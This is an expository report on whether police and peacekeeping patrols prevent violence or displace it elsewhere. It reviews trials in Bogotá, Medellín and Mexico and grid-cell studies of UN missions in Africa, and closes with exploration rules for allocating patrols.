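In the feedback models, an attack that a patrol prevents does not happen anywhere else, but in practice the attackers may go to the next village. Criminologists call this displacement and have looked for it in cities for decades. Most police trials have found little sign of it near the patrolled places, but many were small and measured crime only a block or two away.

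### Forms of displacement

Suppose the police patrol a street every evening to prevent burglaries. A burglar might move to another street (displacement in place), wait until the patrol ends (time), choose houses that officers cannot see from the road (target), start breaking in from the back (method) or switch to another offence, such as shoplifting. If the police arrest the burglar, someone else may take over the street, which criminologists count as displacement to another offender.

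Displacement can do good or harm even if the number of crimes stays the same. A burglar who turns to shoplifting does less damage, and one who turns to armed robbery does more. An evaluation that counts only burglaries would miss both changes.

Researchers know far more about whether crime moves between places than about other forms of displacement. As of 2009, only about one evaluation in 20 had checked whether crime moved to other times. The later Philadelphia trial tested for this and found no sign of it.

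Patrols can also reduce crime on streets where they never go, which is called diffusion of benefits. Offenders may avoid neighbouring streets because they don't know where the patrolled area ends. Or they may decide that the targets still open to them are not worth the extra effort.

Some crime will probably not move at all. Offenders know only some parts of a city well, and unfamiliar streets are riskier for them. In interviews published in 1984, 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. In a later study of drug dealing and prostitution, offenders said they would not move to areas that other offenders seemed to control. A fight that a patrol breaks up outside a bar is also unlikely to resume in another district.

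### The displacement quotient

A common measure of displacement in place is the weighted displacement quotient. It compares three areas before and after the patrols start: the patrolled area $A$, a ring $B$ around it, and a comparison area $C$ that should be too far away for the patrols to affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the quotient is

$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

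Dividing by $C$ removes the effects of region-wide events, such as a bad winter or a ceasefire. Suppose attacks fall from 40 to 20 in the patrolled area, rise from 50 to 55 in the ring and stay at 200 in the comparison area. The top of the fraction is 55/200 − 50/200, or 0.025, and the bottom is 20/200 − 40/200, or −0.1. The quotient is −0.25, so displacement into the ring offset a quarter of the reduction in the patrolled area.

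If the patrolled area has improved, a quotient of zero means the ring has not changed relative to the comparison area. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. At −1 the ring has lost as much as the patrolled area gained, and below −1 the patrols have made things worse overall. If the patrolled area has not improved, the quotient has no useful meaning, because there is no gain that could have spread to the ring or been offset there.

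The quotient is less precise than it looks. Counts of about 50 often differ by ten from one period to the next by chance, so a rise from 50 to 55 is weak evidence of a real change. The quotient also depends heavily on the comparison area. If attacks there had fallen from 200 to 180, the same figures for the patrolled area and the ring would give a quotient of −0.63.

### What the reviews found

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of hot-spot policing, of which 27 were randomised and 51 came from the United States. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller in the randomised trials, but too consistent to be due to chance. Where studies also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to have fallen than risen.

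Other evidence mostly agrees. Pooled results from 16 evaluations of geographically focused policing show that diffusion of benefits is at least as likely as displacement. Pooled results for interventions in larger areas show no significant displacement or diffusion. When police stood guard around the clock in parts of London and Buenos Aires, researchers found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere.

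The typical finding is that crime near a patrolled street does not rise and may fall slightly. This is evidence against the view that displacement is inevitable, but it is less useful for estimating how much displacement there is, because few of the individual trials could have detected a moderate amount.

### Why small trials miss displacement

Suppose police send extra patrols to 30 streets that each had four crimes the year before. The patrols drive away 30 of those crimes, and all 30 happen instead on the 1,500 surrounding streets, which normally have 750 crimes a year in total. On the patrolled streets, crime falls from 120 to 90, just enough for a standard statistical test to distinguish the fall from chance. On the surrounding streets, it rises from 750 to 780, or 4 per cent, but chance alone could easily change that total by 40. Evaluators would report a significant fall in crime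 and no significant displacement, although the total number of crimes had not changed.

Pooling many trials helps with this problem, since about 14 trials like this one, analysed together, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Chance therefore does not fully explain what Braga and colleagues found. But pooling cannot detect crime that moved outside the area researchers measured. They have usually counted crimes within one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres, and some counted them only after the extra patrols had ended. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, similarly criticises most research for covering interventions in only part of a city and considering only the immediate surroundings. It adds that most hot-spot experiments are fairly short, which gives offenders little time to adjust.

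Trial results can also be misleading if patrols push crime into the comparison area. Suppose that patrolled and comparison streets would each have 100 crimes without patrols, and that patrols push 20 crimes from the first group to the second. The patrolled streets then have 80 crimes and the comparison streets 120. Researchers would find a third less crime on the patrolled streets than on the comparison streets, although crime on the patrolled streets fell by only a fifth and the total did not change. They would also miss the displacement, because they would count the crimes that moved as part of the normal level.

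The strongest criticism of the reviews comes from Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), who ran the Bogotá trial. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, they point out that the median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Yet in an earlier version of Braga's review, eight of the 13 estimates of effects on nearby areas had less than a one in 1,000 probability of arising by chance. The Bogotá trial was much larger, but its estimates were far less precise. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many of the small studies understated their uncertainty, for example by treating neighbouring streets as independent of each other. If they are right, the pooled estimates are less certain than they look, and the true effect could be a large increase or a large decrease in nearby crime.

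### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016, Bogotá's new mayor wanted more police on the city's most dangerous streets, and researchers persuaded the city to choose some of them by lottery. The trial covered 1,919 street segments, the stretches of street between two intersections. For eight months, police almost doubled their patrol time on 756 of them, from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also assigned 201 segments to receive better lighting and rubbish collection, including 75 that had extra patrols.

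The police received no additional officers, so the extra patrols took time away from other streets. Each patrol area had about 130 street segments. At most two received extra patrols, and the others lost roughly a minute a day each. A loss that small is unlikely to have raised crime on nearby streets by itself. Officers carried devices that recorded their location about every 30 seconds, so the researchers could check that the extra patrols took place.

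Of the 1,163 streets in the trial that did not receive extra patrols, 705 were within 250 metres of one that did. Displaced crime might have reached these nearby streets, making them a poor comparison, so the researchers divided the 1,163 by distance from the nearest street with extra patrols: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They found no significant difference between the two outer groups and combined them as the comparison. They then estimated the effect on nearby crime using tens of thousands of ordinary streets as well as those in the trial.

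High-crime streets in the city centre are so densely packed that almost any lottery would put a given street near a patrolled one. Simply comparing streets near patrols with those farther away would therefore make the centre's higher crime look like displacement. The researchers simulated the lottery many times to calculate each street's chance of landing in each group, and gave more weight to streets that had landed in a group that was unlikely for them. They also used simulated lotteries to estimate how large an effect could appear by chance if the patrols did nothing. Without these corrections, displacement would have looked much larger and highly significant statistically.

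With the corrections, streets with extra patrols had about 0.1 fewer reported crimes each over the eight months, a fall of 13 per cent that could easily be due to chance. Streets within 250 metres had about 0.017 more crimes each, or one extra crime for every 60 streets. Across some 52,000 streets, that comes to about 870 extra crimes, compared with about 74 prevented on the patrolled streets.

The estimated totals for the whole city, which include the effects of better lighting and rubbish collection, differed by type of crime:

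| Type of crime | Estimated change over eight months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault (part of violent crime) | −60 | −176 to +56 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the difference between property and violent crime is significant at the 10 per cent level. Blattman and colleagues attribute that difference to motive. A thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money and can steal elsewhere, but someone about to start a fight may have calmed down by the time the patrol leaves. The mayor's office estimated that 81 per cent of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights and 12 per cent were contract killings.

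If this explanation is right, peacekeeping patrols may move militia attacks elsewhere instead of preventing them. A militia that wants to loot a village, control a mine or punish a community has a lasting motive, so its attacks, though violent, resemble theft more than a drunken fight.

The evidence that police patrols in Bogotá moved crime to nearby streets is weaker than it sounds in J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*. This summary, by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, says most crime apparently moved, but an estimate as large as the one for nearby streets would arise about 11 per cent of the time even if the patrols had no effect. By these estimates, almost 12 crimes appeared nearby for each one prevented, which is too many for simple displacement. The patrols may have prevented many more crimes than estimated, or thieves who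 moved may have had to steal more often to make the same money, but chance probably accounts for much of the gap. When the researchers instead counted the patrolled streets within 250 metres of each street, the apparent rise became a slight fall.

The trial shows fairly clearly that the programme did not greatly reduce crime overall. The published version (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) rules out a total reduction of more than 2 per cent.

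Changes in reporting probably do not explain the results. Most victims in Bogotá do not report crimes, so the researchers surveyed about 24,000 residents. Those on streets with extra patrols were no more likely than others to say they would report a future crime. Police also did not make more arrests or drug seizures on those streets, so the extra patrols do not seem to have raised recorded crime by uncovering more incidents.

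The difference between property and violent crime is less certain. Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, re-examined the data with a test that isolates the effect on nearby streets. The usual test assumes that the patrols had no effect on any street, so if the data contradict that assumption, the cause could be a change on the patrolled streets, a change nearby or both. Zhong's test compares the real lottery with simulated ones, each time using only streets whose crime count would be the same in both if patrols had no effect on neighbouring streets. Zhong found displacement of violent crime, significant at the 10 per cent level, and no significant displacement of property crime, the reverse of the original finding. The argument about motive may still be right, but the Bogotá data alone are not enough to support it.

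Displacement of this kind would also be hard for forecasting software to detect. One extra crime per 60 streets in eight months would not push any one square to the top of a ranking, so the police would see their hot spots improve and get no warning about other areas.

### Medellín

*Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, by Collazos, García and colleagues, describes a similar trial in Medellín, Colombia, between May and November 2015. The trial randomly assigned 384 of 967 high-crime street segments to extra patrols. Police had been spending about an hour a day on each segment, and the extra patrols raised this to at least 105 minutes, split into seven visits.

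The Inter-American Development Bank's *Policing Experiment in Medellin Hot Spots* reports that vehicle theft fell by 11 per cent, with no direct effect on other crimes. It reports no displacement, and vehicle thefts and assaults also fell in hot spots near the patrolled ones. The patrols may have caused those nearby falls, but when several types of crime are tested at several distances, one or two are likely to seem to change by chance. For crime as a whole, the original analysis found no significant effect on the patrolled streets or on those within 250 metres.

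Sadeghpour and Hartman (2026), in *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings*, estimated the effect of patrols at greater distances, every 50 metres from 50 metres to one kilometre. They used an index that gives more weight to crimes with longer prison sentences. Few streets lie exactly, say, 300 metres from a patrolled one, so they used the nearest streets with data to estimate crime at each distance. The index did not change significantly at any distance. They conclude that large displacement within a kilometre is unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small amount. An earlier re-analysis they mention found hints of an effect between 225 and 425 metres, but these disappeared after adjustment for other differences between the streets.

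The study's estimates are least reliable close to the patrolled streets, where any effect is likely to be strongest. Only about 12 to 14 street segments lie within 100 metres of each hot spot, and in the study's simulations, estimating crime from so few segments could badly distort the result.

The absence of displacement in Medellín is only partly reassuring, because the patrols prevented little crime that could have moved. Blattman and colleagues suggest this may be because organised gangs operate throughout the city and police may be unable to deter them where they hold local power. A mission's patrols might likewise fail to displace armed groups' attacks simply because they fail to prevent them. If more or better-armed patrols did prevent attacks, the Medellín result would be a poor guide to whether attacks would move elsewhere.

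### Drug enforcement in Mexico

Trafficking organisations resemble armed groups more than burglars do, because they have weapons, money and a reason to keep operating after a setback. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) studied what happened when the Mexican government, led by the conservative party PAN, began large-scale efforts against them. Towns that elect PAN mayors may differ from other towns in many ways, so Dell compared towns where the PAN narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so these towns should otherwise be similar.

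Drug-related violence rose substantially in towns where PAN had narrowly won. The evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the organisation in control and that rivals then fought to take its territory. The violence increased in the same place, so this is not displacement, but a trial that measured only displacement elsewhere would give a badly wrong assessment of the policy.

Violence also rose in other places. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* uses a model of Mexico's trafficking routes to predict where drugs would go after a PAN victory made a town harder to pass through. In a hypothetical example, traffickers can reach the border through town A at a cost of 10 or through town B, 200 kilometres away, at a cost of 12. They use A, but switch to B if a crackdown adds 5 to the cost of A. PAN victories diverted drug traffic in this way and increased violence along the alternative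 routes.

Measuring violence in a ring around town A would miss this displacement. The displacement quotient could be zero, or positive if the villages near A became quieter when the traffic left. If B were in the comparison area, the extra violence there would make the crackdown look more successful. To find the displacement, researchers had to know where the traffickers were trying to go and which other roads led there.

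Less organised offenders can do the same on a smaller scale. Blattman and colleagues cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. They also cite evidence that a campaign to take control of Rio de Janeiro's favelas affected crime in places that were not necessarily nearby.

The comparison with peacekeeping has limits. Mexico's crackdowns aimed to weaken trafficking organisations, while protective patrols mainly try to keep attackers away from civilians, so patrols may be less likely to start a fight over territory. Traffickers also have to move goods to a known border, which makes their alternative routes easier to predict than the next target of a militia that attacks for revenge. But many armed groups tax roads, markets and mines, and if a patrol blocks one source of income, the next best source may be several days' travel away.

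## Whether peacekeepers reduce attacks or move them

Researchers who study peacekeeping have mostly asked whether fewer civilians die near the peacekeepers. Rebels usually do kill fewer civilians there. Far fewer researchers have checked whether the violence reappears somewhere else, and their results seem to conflict. In the DRC, fighting appears to shift away from peacekeepers, but across Africa's civil wars, large missions appear to stop it from moving around.

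### Killings near UN bases

Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson (2019), in *Protection Through Presence*, studied UN missions in Africa from 2000 to 2011. They divided the area into cells about 55 km on a side and compared the number of peacekeepers based in each cell each month with whether anyone deliberately killed civilians there. More peacekeepers meant a lower risk of killings by rebels, but not of killings by government forces.

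Smidt repeated this analysis in *Peacekeeping Without Helmets*, a preliminary draft, with 152,633 observations, each covering one cell in one month. Having more troops in the previous month was associated with lower odds of a killing by non-state armed groups, but the coefficient of −0.023 (standard error 0.011) was only just statistically significant. It shrank to −0.008, which could easily be due to chance, when Smidt added the mission's civilian staff, such as human rights officers, to the model. Cells with more civilian staff had fewer killings by these groups. Because civilian staff tend to follow the troops, it is hard to tell which of the two the armed groups respond to.

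A fall in killings across a whole cell is better evidence that peacekeepers reduce attacks, rather than just move them, than a fall on one patrolled street. Each cell covers about 3,000 square kilometres, so if rebels avoid a base by attacking a village 10 km away, that attack is usually still counted in the same cell. The estimate therefore accounts for most short-distance displacement.

Smidt's results also allow a rough check for displacement over longer distances, because the model includes the number of troops in neighbouring cells. If peacekeepers pushed killings into the next cell, cells with more troops next door should have more killings. The model instead estimates slightly fewer killings by non-state groups in those cells, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the benefits spread. The check would also not detect attacks that moved more than one cell away.

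### Darfur and three other conflicts

Phayal, in *Force vs. Legitimacy*, summarises a study of the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur. Phayal divided the region into 214 cells and compared the change in civilian killings in cells that received peacekeepers with the change in cells that did not. Suppose killings fall from 10 to 4 in the first group and from 3 to 2 in the second. The estimated effect is then

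$$(4 - 10) - (2 - 3) = -5$$

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole region equally. Phayal found that peacekeepers reduced killings where they were based, and that having more units in a cell helped.

This method assumes that killings would have changed by the same amount in both groups of cells without peacekeepers, which is doubtful when a war is winding down. If killings had halved everywhere for other reasons, from 10 to 5 in the first group and from 3 to 1.5 in the second, the calculation would still give 3.5 killings prevented by peacekeepers. Beardsley and Gleditsch's *Peacekeeping as Conflict Containment* dates the most intense period of the war in Darfur to between 2003 and 2005, and the joint mission began only in 2008. An earlier African Union force had also been in parts of Darfur for several years, so some areas already had peacekeepers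 in the "before" period.

Phayal found that peacekeeping units in Darfur from countries that spend more on their militaries did not protect civilians any better. Phayal suggests that armed groups may respond less to the peacekeepers' firepower than to the risk that someone will report what they do. In *Better peacekeepers, better protection?*, Haass and Ansorg argue instead that missions with many troops from high-quality militaries deter violence better. Phayal's result does not rule this out, because a country's military budget is a poor guide to what its soldiers bring to Darfur or are willing to risk there.

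Phayal and Prins extended the approach to Sudan, South Sudan, the DRC and Ivory Coast. Using yearly data, they compared each cell mainly with itself in other years, which removes the influence of fixed features such as terrain or distance to the capital. They found that the UN sends troops to violent areas and that harm to civilians falls almost immediately. But a cell that receives peacekeepers after an unusually violent year will probably be less violent the next year, with or without them, and yearly data make it hard to separate that recovery from the effect of the troops.

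### Why rebels seem easier to deter than armies

The difference between rebels and government forces appears repeatedly in this research. Phayal and Prins found it in deployments too, much as Hultman and Corsant-Colat did. In areas without clashes between the army and rebels, missions responded more to killings by rebels than to killings by the government. Phayal and Prins attribute this to reluctance to confront the host government. An army that expects no confrontation has little reason to hold back when peacekeepers arrive, and the government can also keep peacekeepers out of the area.

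The statistical evidence that peacekeepers affect state forces and non-state groups differently is weaker than it looks. In Smidt's replication, the coefficient for killings by state forces was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.037. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.077 to +0.069, so it includes both no effect and an effect three times as strong as the one for non-state groups. Killings by state forces were probably too rare in the data for a precise estimate. The replication therefore found no detectable effect on armies, but it does not show that peacekeepers have no effect on them.

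Gaps in the record could also create such a difference. In the following invented example, peacekeepers prevent 40 per cent of attacks by both sides, but their arrival also brings more attacks to light, especially those by the army, which few people dared to report before:

| | Attacks by rebels | Attacks by the army |
|---|---|---|
| Before: attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Before: share recorded | 60% | 20% |
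| Before: attacks on record | 60 | 20 |
| After: attacks | 60 | 60 |
| After: share recorded | 70% | 40% |
| After: attacks on record | 42 | 24 |

Recorded attacks by the rebels fall by 30 per cent and those by the army rise by 20 per cent, although the peacekeepers had the same effect on both. The political explanation is still the more convincing one, because missions' behaviour supports it. But a mission that used such figures to decide where patrols are effective could withdraw them from the people most afraid of the army.

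### Fighting that moves in the DRC

The DRC provides the most direct evidence that peacekeepers can displace violence. Quarterly data on the country's grid cells from 2000 to 2014, covering both of its recent UN missions, show less violence where peacekeepers were stationed. The data also show that peacekeepers could shift fighting to other areas.

The statistical model behind this result relates the violence in a cell to the peacekeepers there and to the peacekeepers and violence in neighbouring cells. In simplified form,

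$$y_i = \beta x_i + \theta \bar{x}_i + \rho \bar{y}_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the change in violence in cell $i$, $x_i$ is the change in peacekeepers there, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ are the average changes in the neighbouring cells. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the effect of peacekeepers on violence in their own cell, $\theta$ measures their effect on violence in neighbouring cells, and $\rho$ measures how strongly violence in one cell carries over to its neighbours.

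None of these numbers alone shows whether violence has moved. This example uses two neighbouring cells, A and B, and invented values of −3 for $\beta$, 1 for $\theta$ and 0.2 for $\rho$. One unit of peacekeepers arrives in A and none in B, so $y_A = -3 + 0.2\,y_B$ and $y_B = 1 + 0.2\,y_A$. Solving the two equations gives 2.9 fewer incidents in A, called the direct effect, and 0.4 more in B, called the indirect effect. About a seventh of the violence that left A has reappeared in B. If $\rho$ were 0.5, B would have 0.7 fewer incidents, because the spread of calm from A would outweigh the displacement.

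In the DRC, troops better equipped to move and fight away from their bases reduced local violence more. The local effect of ordinary infantry on deaths was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Phayal found no benefit from greater military capacity, but counted killings of civilians, whereas the DRC data count fighting between organised armed groups, including the army. A helicopter or an armoured vehicle may help to break up a battle but do little to protect a village from militiamen who attack at night.

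The evidence from the DRC also tells us less about protecting civilians because it focuses on fighting. Battles that move endanger people at the new location, but rebels can also start killing civilians where there is no fighting.

### Wars that stay in place

Beardsley and Gleditsch studied movement on a much larger scale, using battles between governments and rebels in Africa from 1990 to 2010. For each conflict and year, they drew the smallest polygon without inward bends that contained the battles, leaving out a few isolated ones, and measured how much it overlapped with the previous year's. Most of these wars moved a great deal from year to year, with an average overlap of 45 per cent and virtually none for a quarter of the polygons.

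Conflict zones moved less when peacekeepers were in the country. The estimated coefficient of 0.588 means peacekeepers multiply the odds of overlap by about 1.8, which would raise a conflict zone's overlap from 45 per cent to about 60 per cent. The effect came from missions with at least 1,000 military personnel, and smaller ones made no detectable difference. It was also concentrated among rebels who claimed to fight for a particular ethnic group.

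Beardsley and Gleditsch had expected peacekeepers to hold the fighting in place by reporting troop movements, blocking the main roads, or making the government less willing to drive rebels out of their strongholds with indiscriminate force. They think reporting matters less than the other two, since unarmed observers had no clear effect.

The third mechanism can harm civilians under a rebel group's control, because a group that no longer has to run from the army can settle down and build up its strength under the mission's protection. Beardsley and Gleditsch cite research by Hultman which found that peace operations can increase rebel killings of civilians unless the mission has specific orders to protect them.

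The evidence has two important gaps. Beardsley and Gleditsch knew only whether peacekeepers were in the country, not where, so they could not test whether fighting stopped at the roads the peacekeepers held. The UN may also send missions to wars that are already settling into one place. Beardsley and Gleditsch found that earlier movement of the fighting did not predict how many troops the UN sent, but their estimates were very imprecise and based on only 194 observations.

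The dataset is so small that a single case can matter a lot. Deploying more UN police appeared to make conflict zones move more, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped one observation, a Sudanese rebel group in 2010. Their estimate that peacekeepers are especially good at containing very weak rebels rests on four observations, three of them from the same conflict.

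### How both results can be true

Suppose a war covers an area of 300 by 300 km, or about 30 grid cells. The mission opens a base in a cell near the middle, and the rebels shift their attacks to the next cell. The grid data show this shift, but the outermost battles are still in the same places, so the polygon overlaps completely with last year's. Peacekeepers can therefore keep a war from spreading beyond its existing area while moving the fighting around inside it. Most of the harm that matters to a patrol planner would occur at this smaller scale.

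The type of mission may also matter. Beardsley and Gleditsch expect containment because peacekeepers normally defend positions and do not pursue rebels. An army that pursues rebels gives them a reason to keep moving. In 2013 the Security Council authorised an "intervention brigade" to carry out offensive operations against armed groups in the DRC. The data on containment end in 2010, while the DRC data run to 2014 and so include the brigade's early operations. Neither set of results directly tests whether offensives scatter armed groups while defensive posts keep them in place, though this is plausible.

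### Missions that made no difference

Peacekeepers do not always reduce violence where they are stationed. According to Smidt, Costalli's study of the Bosnian war found no protective effect, which Smidt connects with the small number of troops and their limited mandate to observe. Phayal and Prins report that Costalli's own explanation is that small forces tend to arrive after violence has broken out, too late to prevent it. If that is right, Bosnia supports the case for forecasting, but only for missions with enough troops to act on a forecast.

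Hultman, Kathman and Shannon studied African civil wars between 1991 and 2008 and concluded that large missions with suitable mandates prevent civilian killings. *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* reports that Kocher examined the same dataset and found little evidence of any effect. Their dispute is about whole countries, where many things change when a mission arrives, so the local studies are more useful for deciding where to patrol.

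UN peacekeepers patrolled the Malian side of the border with Burkina Faso but could not cross it, and villages on both sides have similar populations and colonial histories. *Communal Peace*, a chapter of a 2025 book by Nomikos, compares cells 10 km across within 100 km of the border, month by month from 2014 to 2020. The estimated probability of communal violence, meaning violence between non-state groups, was 32 per cent on the Burkinabè side and 15 per cent on the Malian side. These levels seem very high for a single month in such small cells, so the difference between the two sides is probably more informative than either figure.

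Accounts of this research differ. *Does UN Peacekeeping Prevent Communal Violence?* (Nomikos, Sener and Williams, 2021) reported a 17 per cent reduction, which matches the 17-percentage-point gap in the book. Smidt lists a 2023 version, about violence against civilians, among the studies that found no effect, but *Does UN Peacekeeping Protect Civilians?* claims "robust causal evidence" in its abstract that peacekeepers do protect them. The evidence from the border is therefore much firmer for disputes between communities than for attacks by armed groups on civilians, and it does not clearly show that peacekeeping failed there.

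Nomikos also found that the peacekeepers' nationality mattered in Mopti, the region on the Malian side. Sending 500 Togolese troops to an area was associated with a fall in the probability of communal violence from 14 to 2 per cent, while sending 500 Senegalese troops made no detectable difference. Nomikos's explanation is that the Fulani, an ethnic group, have political influence in Senegal, so Senegalese troops may seem less impartial in disputes that involve Fulani in Mali. But the two contingents served in different places, so local conditions could account for some of the gap. If Nomikos is right, an allocation system that treats all patrols as interchangeable will produce wrong estimates of how much some of them reduce violence.

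### Retaliation against civilians

Peacekeepers can also make civilians less safe. Smidt cites cross-national research by Wood, Kathman and Gent and by Di Salvatore, Ruggeri and Polo suggesting that killings rise when missions support counter-insurgency. Rebels who are losing on the battlefield attack civilians instead, because civilians cannot fight back. These attacks can also frighten people out of giving the army information, or force them to hand over food and recruits.

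Joint patrols with the army can shift violence from one target to another, and a mission that counted only battles would see this as success. Suppose the patrols reduce clashes in a district from 20 to 10 a month, while attacks on villages rise from 5 to 12. Total incidents have fallen from 25 to 22, but attacks on villages have more than doubled. Forecasts that cover only fighting involving a government would also miss this increase, and a mission relying on them could send the patrols elsewhere just as the villages need them.

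Pro-government forces may retaliate too. Nomikos argues in *Unintended Consequences* that UN support for central governments can empower undisciplined soldiers, paramilitaries and warlords to settle local scores. Their victims then strike back, which provokes further reprisals. This risk is serious for missions that patrol with the host army, but it does not mean that every joint patrol causes reprisals. A daily patrol that guards a school puts much less pressure on a rebel group than an offensive against its camps.

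### Why simple comparisons mislead

All of these studies have to account for how the UN chooses where peacekeepers go. As Nomikos points out in *Research Design*, missions go to violent settings, so places with peacekeepers would have more violence even without them. If peacekeepers cut attacks in a dangerous district from 12 a month to 9, it will still have three times as many as a quiet district with 3 attacks and no peacekeepers.

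Comparing a district with its own past can produce the opposite error. Suppose a district averages 5 attacks a month but has 12 in one month, and the mission then sends troops. The next month will probably have about 5 even if the troops do nothing, yet they will seem to have cut attacks by 58 per cent. If attacks are instead rising steadily, from 4 to 6 to 8 a month, and peacekeepers hold the next month to 9 when it would have been 10, they will seem to have failed.

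Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, including matching, which compares places with peacekeepers only to similar places without them. When Smidt did this, about a tenth of the cell-months remained, and the coefficient for killings by non-state groups hardly changed, from −0.023 to −0.020. The result is therefore less likely to come from comparing war zones with peaceful areas. But matching can only use what researchers have measured, such as population, terrain and recent violence. A commander may send troops because an informant has reported that a militia is gathering, and no dataset on the cell would include that.

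Another approach uses an instrument, something that influences where peacekeepers go but has no other connection with the violence. Smidt's instrument combines the total number of peacekeepers in Africa with a cell's distance from the capital, presumably because missions with more troops can send them farther out. This works only if remote areas do not become more or less dangerous for other reasons when the total rises. That is hard to guarantee, because the UN sends more peacekeepers to Africa when wars there get worse, and some of those wars are worst far from the capital.

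A border comparison avoids the problem of commanders choosing the most violent villages, since no village on the Burkinabè side could receive UN patrols. But the two sides have different governments and armies, and any effect of those differences would look like an effect of the peacekeepers.

Displacement is an even bigger problem for the border comparison, because armed groups can cross where patrols cannot. The region where Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso meet has porous borders and some of the worst violence in the Sahel. Suppose that without peacekeepers both sides would have had a 23.5 per cent probability of violence, and that patrols pushed just over a third of the outbreaks on the Malian side into Burkina Faso. The two sides would then have probabilities of 15 and 32 per cent, which match the published figures, even though the patrols had prevented no violence. Displacement on that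 scale is unlikely for quarrels over a particular field or well, but much easier to imagine for mobile armed groups. The method is therefore least reliable for attacks by these groups, which are the ones peacekeepers most need to prevent.

The studies of grid cells have a milder version of this weakness, since rebels may move to a distant cell that serves as a comparison. Accounting for troops in neighbouring cells helps only if the attackers do not go far.

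### What carries over from cities

Police trials usually find that crime near a patrolled street does not rise. No trial has randomly assigned peacekeeping patrols and then tracked the armed groups, so judging whether that finding applies to a mission depends partly on reasoning about how armed groups differ from street offenders.

Armed groups differ from burglars most obviously in their mobility. Many burglars stick to the parts of a city they know, while the conflict zones in Beardsley and Gleditsch's data often moved almost completely within a year. More than half of insurgencies since 1945 have also operated across international borders, where a mission's patrols cannot follow.

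Armed groups also have commanders. When police patrol a street, each thief has to notice and decide what to do, and some will give up for the evening. A rebel commander who learns of a patrol from lookouts can order everyone to another village. But if leaders fear exposure, as Phayal suggests, they may restrain their fighters everywhere, and the attacks will not move. That depends on whether they expect news of attacks in other villages to get out too. If they do not, the same fear gives them a reason to attack where nobody is watching.

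An armed group's political aims can make displacement more or less likely. A group that wants to show that the government cannot protect people can do so in almost any undefended village, so it is likely to move its attacks elsewhere. A group that wants to punish one community for helping its enemies cannot do so by attacking a different one. It may wait for the patrol to leave, or attack members of the community on the road to market.

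Income and local support also tie armed groups to a place. A militia that lives off a mine, a toll road or a valley's harvest loses its income if it leaves, and a rival may take over. Groups that depend on one ethnic community for recruits and shelter are also less free to move, which fits the finding that peacekeepers contain such groups best. The greater danger is probably that these groups stay and change their methods, for example from raiding villages to kidnapping or extortion.

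The finding from cities is therefore most likely to apply when attackers are local and have few other places to go, as in a land dispute between neighbouring villages. It is least likely to apply to a mobile group with a central command and many possible targets. A fall in attacks near the patrols is good news in a local dispute, but with a mobile group it means little until the mission has checked everywhere else the group can reach. That may include places where the mission has no patrols and few people are willing to report an attack.

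## Patrol plans that allow for missing data and adapting attackers

When patrols push attackers out of one area, the attackers may go where the mission knows least. To plan for this, a mission can set aside some patrols for places it is unsure about, so that it keeps learning about them. It can also make its patrols partly random, so that attackers who study them cannot predict where the next one will go. Researchers have developed both ideas mainly for police forces and wildlife parks.

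### Setting aside patrols to learn

Suppose a mission can send one patrol a day to either of two districts. It has visited district A 50 times and found an attack on five of those visits (10 per cent). It has visited district B five times and found none. A planner who always picks the district with the higher recorded attack rate will choose A every day. But if the true rate in B is 20 per cent, there is still about a one in three chance that five visits would find nothing. If patrols are the only source of data, the estimate for B then stays at zero for good, even if the mission reweights discovered incidents.

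Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler repeatedly chooses among several machines and learns what each one pays only by playing it. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and trying machines whose payouts are still uncertain is called exploration.

The simplest remedy is to send one patrol in ten to B whatever the record shows. After 100 days B has had ten more visits, and there is a 62 per cent chance that its recorded rate is higher than A's 10 per cent. After 300 days the chance is 88 per cent, and the planner can move most of the patrols to B.

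A more refined rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each district's record and sends the patrol to the district with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{3 \ln t}{2 n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the share of visits to district $i$ that found an attack, $n_i$ is the number of visits there, and $t$ is the number of visits to all districts. In the example, A scores 0.45 and B scores 1.10, so the next patrol goes to B. A district's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the planner eventually stops favoring a quiet district, but this takes a long time when attacks are this rare. If visits to B kept finding nothing, the rule would send 26 patrols there in a row before returning to A, which few commanders would accept.

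In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020) designed an algorithm called LIZARD to reduce the patrol effort park rangers need for exploration. It assumes that places with similar terrain and wildlife have similar amounts of poaching, so a visit to one also reduces uncertainty about the others. It also ignores the number of past visits when it calculates the bonus. Otherwise, a long history of patrols in A would make A's bonus tiny, and the algorithm would waste many patrols on B first.

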